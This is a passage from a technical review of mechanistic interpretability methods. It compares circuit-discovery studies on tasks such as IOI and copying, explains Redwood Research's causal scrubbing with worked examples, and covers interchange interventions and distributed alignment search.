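Chen and colleagues explain this by supposing that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. A circuit then gives the right answer whenever its edges' contributions add up to more than zero. With thousands of edges, a vast number of sets reach nearly the same total, and many of those sets barely overlap. Chen and colleagues prove that such circuits exist if the contributions are approximately linear and the model's answer has some margin for error.

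They conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for IOI that are all active normally, unlike backups that take over after damage. Their figures cast doubt on this. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the edges outside both circuits interfere.

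The shared edges do seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues kept only the edges common to many of their circuits, 11 edges were enough for over 90% accuracy. Three of these edges, which form the same path through head 10.7, reached 86.7% on their own.

The wiring suggests how three edges could do this. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit it receives no query or key signal, so it must attend equally to every token. The subject's name appears twice, so the head should lower that name's logit more than the other's. If this explanation is right, the circuit is accurate but poorly describes how GPT-2 does the task, because it picks the right name by counting occurrences, without the S-inhibition heads that direct attention in the full model.

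Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these three edges. Removing the edges from the circuits they had found cut average accuracy on IOI to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded the edges found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when they searched separately on prompts where the correct name comes first and prompts where it comes second, they found accurate circuits that contained none of the three edges. This is weak evidence of an alternative mechanism, because a circuit tested on only one order can succeed by always outputting the name in that position.

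How much circuits disagree also depends on what they have to match. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI from different random starts. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when training rewarded only the right answer, and by 34% when it rewarded matching the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. At least some of the disagreement therefore comes from using a target that is easy to match.

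### One mechanism behind different circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation, so structural differences alone aren't evidence of different mechanisms. Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers.

The main task was copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The conditions differed only in how common the words were in the training data. ACDC produced 75 circuits from four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three samples of each, across five Pythia models.

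In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. That small gap was statistically reliable, and it could suggest that the model has partly separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this idea in several ways:

- **Adding edges.** They started with the edges common to all conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others. Specialised edges would have helped the other bands much less.
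- **Keeping the common part.** Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest.
- **Swapping activations.** They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In all models but the smallest, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

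To check that these tests can detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

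A repeat of the main transfer tests on subject-verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but worked across frequency bands. Still, word frequency is a mild change, and there is little reason to expect a model to copy rare words by a different rule. The tests also treated each edge as one unit across all token positions, so they could miss mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models have several independent pathways, because doing so would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

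The two papers disagree partly because they use "mechanism" differently. Chen and colleagues treat subgraphs as distinct mechanisms if they differ in structure and can each do the task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues ask whether the subgraphs compute anything different. Applying the second paper's swapping and transfer tests to the first paper's low-overlap circuits would help settle the question. Both papers agree that finding one faithful circuit doesn't justify calling it *the* mechanism for a task.

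Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, keeping the edges that appear in most of them, and testing every circuit on every condition. They also warn against the common shortcut of keeping all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit instead of only the selected ones. In the largest model, this shortcut raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points, which made a circuit that had failed as specified look nearly perfect.

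### Circuits that depend on the wording

Wu and colleagues measured how much the circuits for different sentence templates overlap. Overlap can mislead, so a better test is whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

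They began by deliberately mixing two unrelated tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama and kept the top 5% of edges:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
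| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who mistook the mixed prompts for a single task would see a highly faithful circuit and could try to explain two mechanisms as one.

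To find out whether this happens within ordinary tasks, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The variants changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but kept the rule that determines the answer. For each pair, they tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. A circuit failed if it was less faithful on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated sampling noise.

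Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. In one of the worst failures, a circuit found in Qwen on prompts that ask about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Other failures may be small, since any drop larger than the noise counts as one.

A circuit can transfer in only one direction because one variant's mechanism includes everything the other needs, so one-way transfer doesn't prove that the model uses two mechanisms. In the copying experiments, circuits for rare words also did better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size can't explain the one-way results here, because all circuits for a given model kept the same share of edges.

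Edge overlap was again a poor predictor of transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, only for the seven pairs that failed in both directions.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits:

1. Compute edge scores for each prompt separately.
2. Mark the highest-scoring edges on each prompt, and compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt.
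3. Group prompts with similar patterns.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group.

The method always separated the deliberately mixed tasks. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of those seven pairs, different groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, while random groups showed a boundary in two. On the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also specified how many variants the method should look for within each task, which a researcher studying a new task wouldn't know. They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

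A circuit that works for only one prompt template can still be a correct account of how the model handles that template, but naming it after the whole task is a mistake. A researcher who wants to make a claim about the whole task can test the finished circuit on each template separately to see where the claim fails.

### When the score favours the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, which assumes that the circuit with the higher score is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption on pairs of circuits with equal numbers of edges or heads. They scored faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts and measured behaviour on another 100, usually by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They count a pair as misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does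 worse on the behavioural measure.

They ran four search methods on four tasks in pretrained models: IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation and completing acronyms. Each method ran up to 30 times per task, and the comparisons are between circuits from the same method. The table shows the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked and, in brackets, how many percentage points of behaviour the favoured circuit lost on average in those pairs:

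| Search method | Resampled values | Mean values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

With resampled values, the average loss is less than two points (two prompts in 100), so many of these pairs are close enough that a different set of test prompts could reverse the result. The losses are larger when the faithfulness test uses zeros, especially for learned masks.

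The problem doesn't depend on the search methods. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping some parts of published ones for others. Faithfulness measured with resampled values misranked 4–8% of the resulting pairs of circuits on the four tasks. Measured with zeros on Greater-Than, it misranked 53%, and the favoured circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally take input from some of the outside signals that the test replaces. For example, an MLP in the circuit may add a helpful signal only when its total input is above a threshold. If replacing the outside signals pushes the input below that threshold, the MLP stops adding the signal, although it works normally in the full model. Another circuit may score higher because its parts depend less on the replaced signals.

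To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and in which the favoured circuit was at least half a point worse. They then restored some of the outside signals to their full-model values on the same prompt, using the same locations for both circuits except where a connection was already part of the circuit. They tried up to 50 random choices of locations per pair on the first set of prompts, then checked the successful ones on the second.

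In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice made faithfulness favour the better circuit on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The ranking therefore depends on the outside signals. But 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a ranking when the scores are close, so the 96-case result would be more informative alongside the rate at which the same procedure reverses *correct* rankings. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself, so they use restoration as a diagnostic rather than as a new score.

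A bigger problem is that the measure of behaviour used to decide which circuit is better also involves running the circuit with resampled values outside it, so it has the same kind of distortion. When faithfulness uses zeros or means, a misranking shows that two replacement methods rank the circuits differently, not that resampling is right. When faithfulness also uses resampled values, both measurements put the circuit in the same kind of altered context, so the misrankings, including the 13–24% in the first column, must come from the different metrics or prompts. KL divergence and answer agreement can easily give different rankings, because a small change in probabilities may flip a close answer while a large change elsewhere leaves the answer the same.

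Geng and colleagues defend their measure by showing that known circuits score well on it. The reference circuits in ten models built to contain them scored 97–100%, the published IOI circuit scored 99%, and scores generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a circuit's parts. The published Python documentation circuit scored only 34%, but that circuit was already doubtful. They accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them, so their results concern only the ranking of behaviour.

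Using several faithfulness metrics helps only partly. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%) between circuits from the searches, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave the worse circuit a better score. In 144 of those cases, that circuit was at least five points worse. When two circuits of the same size have similar faithfulness, it is safer to treat them as tied, then compare each circuit's answers with the model's on new prompts, using more than one kind of replacement value.

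## Testing a full explanation by causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score depends on which parts a circuit keeps, but not on what researchers think those parts do. Wang and colleagues guessed wrongly what the position signal in their IOI circuit encodes, but a correct guess would not have changed the circuit's score. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, proposed a way to test the whole explanation.

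An explanation implies which activations are interchangeable. If a head only detects whether a name is repeated, its output on one prompt with a repeated name should work as well as its output on any other such prompt. Causal scrubbing randomly swaps such interchangeable activations throughout the network at once, then checks whether the model still does its task.

### Turning an explanation into swaps

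A hypothesis consists of three things:

- $G$, the computational graph of the network, including the calculation of its loss
- $I$, a smaller graph that a person can read, in which each node computes something simple
- $c$, a map that matches each node of $I$ to a node of $G$

Every arrow in $I$ needs a counterpart in $G$. Any part of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is unimportant under the hypothesis. Researchers can rewrite $G$, for example by splitting a sum into separate terms, as long as the rewritten graph gives the same output on every input.

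In Chan and colleagues' example, a network takes three numbers and outputs true or false. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, node B checks whether the second does, and node D checks whether at least one of them does. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number are unimportant.

The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so a researcher can replace A's activation on one input with its activation on the other. The same swap isn't allowed for B, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input. It is allowed for D, because both inputs have at least one number above 3 in the first two places.

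The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input:

```
scrub(node, ref):
    if node is the input: return ref
    other = random input
    for each parent of node in G:
        if the parent has a counterpart in I:
            new = random input that agrees with ref
                  on the counterpart's value
            value = scrub(parent, new)
        else:
            value = parent's activation on other
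    return node's output, computed from these values
```

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), with the label "true". One run might draw these inputs:

| Node | What the new input must share | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | With (5, 6, 7): one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | With (8, 0, 4): the first number exceeds 3 | (6, 1, 9) |
| B | With (8, 0, 4): the second number doesn't exceed 3 | (7, 2, 5) |
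| C | Nothing | (1, 9, 2) |

A takes the 6 from its own input and its other two numbers from another random input, because only the first number should affect its output. D then combines a "yes" from A with a "no" from B. Both would have been "yes" on (5, 6, 7), but the final answer should be the same under the hypothesis. If D responds differently when both numbers exceed 3, the output will change and the loss may rise. The reference input supplies only the label and the conditions for choosing other inputs.

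The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss. Redwood Research uses values from real inputs instead of zeros or means because the hypothesis is that a part carries no relevant information, not that the model would work equally well without it.

The usual score is the "loss recovered":

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

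Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is its loss when the behaviour under study is disrupted. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. The score can be negative or above 100%, and it depends heavily on the baseline.

### A parenthesis checker

Redwood's team first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it was 99.99% accurate on the random strings in the test. A balanced string has equally many opening and closing parentheses, and its nesting depth never goes below zero. The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the second.

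Based on earlier work on this model, the team thought that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and whether it starts with an opening one, while head 2.1 checks the nesting depth. All three heads would use information from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string.

To test the roles of the three later heads, the team replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on another string that gave the same result on that head's check. All other contributions came from a random string. Further hypotheses specified how the heads got their information:

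| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 and 2.0 check equal counts; 2.1 checks depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Same, plus how 1.0 and 2.0 use head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Same roles, plus how 2.1 checks each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Everything above combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
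| Baseline: outputs shuffled among strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score from 88% to 93%, mainly by halving the loss on balanced strings. But 88% wouldn't have looked like a failure by itself, and the team knew about the missing check only from plotting head 2.0's output on strings that start with a closing parenthesis. The incomplete description and the better one give the same result on most random strings, so the mistake lowered the score only slightly.

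More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps and usually score lower. The combined hypothesis used up to 51 different strings in a single run, including a separate one for each position that head 2.1 reads. A false alarm at any one position can make head 2.1 reject the whole string, so even small errors in the explanation add up.

A control experiment also weakens the evidence about head 0.0. Scrubbing under the hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on it recovered 88% of the loss. Replacing head 0.0's output on those routes with its output on a random string still recovered 84%, so most of that 88% doesn't depend on the claim about head 0.0.

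The baseline makes these percentages look better than they are. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. By the same formula, this constant guess recovers 87% of the loss, more than the full explanation's 72%. The team acknowledged the problem and noted that the scrubbed model remains very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to its loss. They expected that adjusting its confidence would bring its loss below the constant guess's. Its accuracy somewhat supports this expectation, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74%.

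### Correcting the textbook account of induction

The team's other case study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, shows how a failed test can improve an explanation. It examines a model that has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads, which help the model continue repeated text.

The tests used web text, at positions where the current token is one for which induction often helps. The model's loss there was 0.160, and giving the two induction heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of that 0.053 difference, so they aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

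This case study mostly used a simplified version of the algorithm, which paired each text with one unrelated text and took from it every signal that was unimportant under the hypothesis. The scores therefore show which routes carry useful information, but give little evidence about what the heads compute from it.

The team tested the textbook account's claims about queries, keys and values separately and together, then revised them:

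| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Run four first-layer heads normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Replace three of them with a simpler description | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
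| 5. Describe exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The 35% score showed that the textbook account was seriously incomplete, and the separate scores suggested that the queries were its weakest part. Revision 1 added the transformed copies of the current token that first-layer heads pass on, and revision 2 allowed for matches longer than one token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later made similar changes in their path-patching study.

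To find what was missing, the team looked at what the first-layer heads attend to. Three of them often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in a passage, for example, head 0.2 attended to all the earlier ones. Averaging its attention over many texts hides this pattern, because the repeated words occur in different places. In revision 3, the team ran these three heads and the previous-token head without restrictions, which raised the score to 91% but left the heads' behaviour unexplained.

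Revision 4 replaced that gap with a testable claim. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same value vector, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to the current one. If $a$ is a head's real output and $b$ is the output it would have if it attended only to the current token, then

$$a=b+(a-b)$$

The researchers kept $b$ from the original text and took the difference, $a-b$, from the unrelated text. The queries still recovered 97%, so the simpler description accounted for nearly everything the induction heads' queries use from these three heads. The overall score fell to 86% because the previous-token head was again restricted.

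That head sometimes skips the previous token, for example when it is "a", "an" or part of an apostrophe. In revision 5, the team used a short list of rules for these exceptions to sort positions into typical and atypical, and swapped the head's attention only between positions of the same type. This brought the score back to 89%. The team described the rules as clearly incomplete, since different exceptions make the head attend to different places.

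### Explanations that pass too easily

As with path patching, a hypothesis in which everything matters always gets a perfect score. The team demonstrated this on the parenthesis checker with a single-node hypothesis, whose only claim was that the model's output represents whether the string is balanced. It recovered 100% of the loss but didn't explain how the model works.

Causal scrubbing tests whether the information in an explanation is sufficient, but not whether all of it is necessary. When Variengien used the method on the IOI circuit, he left the MLPs on every path of the circuit unscrubbed because the original study hadn't examined them. A good score in that experiment would not be evidence of what the MLPs do.

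One response is to compare hypotheses by how specific they are as well as how much loss they recover. The team preferred revision 4 of the induction account to revision 3 because it was more specific, despite its lower score. They also experimented with training explanations by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping more of the residual stream.

The method also doesn't test the exact value that a node computes. In the three-number example, the hypotheses "A checks whether the first number exceeds 3" and "A checks whether the first number is 3 or less" sort the inputs into the same two groups. Both allow the same swaps at A, so the test can't distinguish them. A hypothesis that is too detailed can also pass. If A only distinguishes numbers above 3 from the rest, the hypothesis that it stores the exact number still allows only swaps that leave A's value unchanged.

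A similar problem occurs when one node of the explanation covers a large part of the network. The hypothesis "this part sorts a list" can pass the test no matter which sorting method the network uses. Splitting the node into the steps of a specific method makes the test stricter, because the network's intermediate activations must then match those steps.

The dataset also limits what the test can detect. If two properties always occur together in the data, an explanation based on the wrong one can still pass. If no other text has the property that a swap requires, the original text is the only available replacement, and the swap tests nothing. The method is also awkward for continuous quantities because it requires exact agreement. A head that tracks a proportion should work almost as well with 0.51 as with 0.50, but the standard algorithm doesn't allow that swap. Redwood Research worked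 on a version that assigns probabilities to swaps instead, but hadn't settled questions such as how to combine two of these hypotheses.

### How a false explanation can score well

The score compares average losses, so improvements on some inputs can offset damage on others. Suppose a model adds up a list whose last number is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. We test the false hypothesis that the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing leaves that number unchanged half the time, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, it replaces 1 with −1, which corrects the answer. In the remaining quarter, it replaces −1 with 1, and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

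Comparing the losses on each input before averaging would reveal the mistake. Redwood Research preferred averages because it usually aimed to explain a model's average performance, and comparing every output would also require explaining the model's random errors. Goldowsky-Dill, who also worked on causal scrubbing, used the stricter comparison in the path-patching study. This is probably one reason the study's best score for induction was 73.5%, compared with 89–91% here, though the hypotheses and test data also differed.

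Scrubbing can also improve a model by making its errors independent. Two noisy signals harm performance more when they always err in the same direction, and scrubbing can prevent this by drawing them from different inputs. This seems to have happened with the parenthesis checker. Adding detail to one version of the claim about head 2.1 should have made the test harder, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. The team didn't consider the improvement justified.

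An explanation can even introduce knowledge that the model lacks. In another of the team's examples, a model guesses an unpredictable bit, 0 or 1. On easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0, so the best policy is to guess on easy rounds and pass on hard ones, which averages 0.25 points.

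The false hypothesis is that the model's output represents its guess on easy rounds and the correct answer on hard rounds. For a hard round whose answer is 1, scrubbing can substitute the model's output from any hard round whose answer is 1 or any easy round on which the model guesses 1. About half of the replacements come from easy rounds, and these always give the correct answer to the hard round. The scrubbed model averages 5 points on hard rounds, up from 0, and 0.25 on easy rounds, down from 0.5. Its overall average is about 2.6, more than ten times the model's real score.

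### Letting an opponent add details

Redwood Research proposed an adversarial version of the test to catch such cases. An opponent can add details to the explanation, and the test then allows a swap only if it is consistent with both the original explanation and the additions. If an addition changes the score substantially, the original explanation left out something that matters.

In the guessing game, the opponent would add that the type of round matters. Hard rounds could then be swapped only with other hard rounds, where the model passes, and the average would return to 0.25. This large change would show that the hypothesis was false. For the IOI circuit, an opponent could add the negative name movers to an explanation that had omitted them.

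This wouldn't fix every example. In the addition task, suppose the opponent adds that the last number matters. The error is then 2 on every input, so the average doesn't change. No way of dividing the inputs into groups changes the average, because swaps from 1 to −1 and from −1 to 1 remain equally common within each group. A different opponent, who could choose the most damaging swap each time, would always use 1 as the last number. The average error would then rise to 3 and reveal the problem.

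The team didn't have a complete version of the adversarial test. An opponent might describe the network with a differently structured graph, and the team didn't know how to combine explanations that divide the computation in incompatible ways. They also doubted that any efficient test could reject every false explanation. A failed scrub is therefore stronger evidence than a successful one. If an explanation were exactly right, none of the swaps it allows should reduce the model's average performance.

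### What researchers use instead

In a later review, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who helped develop causal scrubbing, said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Redwood stopped working on interpretability, and Shlegeris saw little follow-up to the method.

Causal scrubbing can require a lot of compute because it gives each path through the model its own copy of the input, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth. A 12-layer transformer has 24 attention and MLP steps, and a path can go through or around each one, so there are about 17 million paths even before separating the attention heads. The algorithm only has to follow the paths in the explanation, so it is most practical for small models or short explanations.

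The simplified version has had more influence on later circuit research, and path patching and ACDC test routes in much the same way. They need much less computation and don't require a researcher to say what each node represents, but they therefore don't test claims about what nodes represent. The search for the most damaging removals in parameter decomposition resembles the adversarial idea.

Sharkey and colleagues also discuss validating explanations by studying "model organisms", networks chosen for close study much as biologists choose fruit flies, and by testing interpretability methods on shared benchmarks. For claims about what a particular component represents, the main alternative is the interchange intervention. Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, while an interchange intervention can also make swaps that should change it in a specific way.

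## Testing which variable a component carries

Researchers use interchange interventions to test claims such as "this location holds the sum of the first two numbers." They replace the location's activation with the values it takes on many other inputs, one at a time, and count how often the network gives the answer the claim predicts.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues based this test on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a more detailed one. Here the detailed model is the network, and the simple one is an algorithm with a few named variables. An alignment matches each variable to a location in the network and translates activations there into values of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

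$$\tau\big(N_{L\leftarrow l}(x)\big)=A_{V\leftarrow \tau(l)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every value $l$. The left side runs the network $N$ with location $L$ set to $l$, then translates the result with $\tau$. The right side translates first, then runs the algorithm $A$ with the matching variable $V$ set to the translated value. Both routes have to give the same result.

Nobody can try every possible activation, so researchers use activations that the network produces on real inputs. They call the network's current input the "base" and the input that supplies the replacement activation the "source". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later extended the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons, and treated activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing as special cases of the theory.

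The Stanford AI Lab uses an example like the earlier one, a network that adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is again that one location holds $S=a+b$. With the base input (1, 3, 5) and the source input (4, 5, 6), the swap should change $S$ from 4 to 9, and so change the answer from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14.

Some source inputs are more informative than others. This table keeps the base input (1, 3, 5) and shows the answer that each possible content of the location would produce:

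| Source | Sum of the first two | First number only | Sum of all three | Nothing the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| (4, 3, 6) | 12 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| (2, 2, 7) | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The source input (4, 5, 6) separates all four possibilities. With (4, 3, 6), a location that holds only the first number would also pass the test. With (2, 2, 7), a location that the network ignores would also pass.

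Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\left[\text{network's answer after swap } i=\text{algorithm's answer after swap } i\right]$$

On the three swaps in the table, a location holding the sum of the first two numbers scores 100%. A location holding only the first number scores 33%, but so does an unused location, so IIA scores need a baseline for comparison. With random digits from 0 to 9, two inputs have the same $S$ 6.7% of the time, so an unused location would score about 6.7%. If the answer is only true or false, the baseline is often near 50%.

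A network can perform its task perfectly and still have a low IIA, because it may use a different algorithm from the hypothesized one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns the test into a training method. It trains the network on swapped activations as well as ordinary inputs, so that the network learns to compute the chosen variables in the chosen places.

Causal scrubbing tests more strictly whether an explanation is complete, because it replaces everything that is unimportant according to the explanation, while an interchange intervention usually leaves the rest of the network running normally. Interchange interventions are a stricter test of what a location does, since they include swaps that should change the answer. They also score each swap separately, so an improvement on one input can't offset an error on another.

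### Readable but unused information

Training a probe to read $S$ from the location would be easier than making all these swaps, but a probe can decode information the network never uses, as with $b^2$ in the earlier $a^2+b$ model.

A three-unit network that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed makes the reason clear. For an input $x$, its hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

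$$0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

A probe can read $x$ from both $h_1$ and $h_3$ without error, but the output weight on $h_1$ is 0, so changing $h_1$ never changes the output. An interchange intervention, unlike the probe, shows that the network uses only $h_3$.

Probes can still help to narrow the search. The Stanford AI Lab suggests using them to pick promising locations, which interchange interventions then test.

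### Learning where a variable lies

Early tests matched each variable to its own group of neurons. This fails when a network spreads two variables over the same neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two hidden neurons. The network answers "true" only if both of its inputs, $p$ and $q$, are 1. Its hidden activations are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

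$$h_1=0.94p-0.34q,\qquad h_2=0.34p+0.94q$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is above 1.8. Suppose we hypothesize that $h_1$ holds $p$. The base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so swapping $p$ should change the answer to "true". But $h_1$ is 0.60 on the source and $h_2$ is 0.94 on the base, so their sum is 1.54 and the answer stays "false".

The hypothesis fails only because it is wrong about where the variable is stored. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal $p$ and $q$ exactly. Swapping the $p$ coordinate and then restoring the original rotation gives the activations for (1, 1), and the network answers "true".

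Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and apply the current rotation to the activations at the chosen location.
2. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base activation with those of the source.
3. Undo the rotation and finish the base run.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, without changing the network's weights.

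The researcher chooses the location and $k$. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns the number of coordinates too, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that checks whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. It answers "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. They hypothesized that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With 16 neurons in each layer and eight rotated coordinates for each pair, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. IIA fell to 0.57 in the second layer and to chance (0.50) in the third.

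Searching over groups of neighbouring neurons in the first layer gave a score of only 0.60. The neuron groups closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73, so the search had missed better options, but no tested set of whole neurons came near 1.00. All these scores come from the data used to train the rotations, although the network itself also worked on new objects.

A component can get a perfect score even when it is labeled with the wrong variable. Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of layer 9 that seemed to record whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained another rotation inside that part and found that it split into one piece for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the part seemed to store the two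 words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the pair-matching network stayed at chance, which supports the claim that the network stores whether the objects match rather than the objects themselves.

As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed the pair-matching task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA on small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The results for large layers make this less reassuring, because language models also have large layers.

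### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network also gives a worked example of the misleading patches mentioned earlier, which change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Patching along one direction $v$, a vector of length 1, changes the base activation to

$$h' = h_{\text{base}}+\big(v^\top h_{\text{source}}-v^\top h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

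For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ adds 2 to each of those units, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the true location, $h_3$, would produce the same output, but here $h_3$ still holds its old value. The patch works only by changing $h_2$, which is 0 on every normal input.

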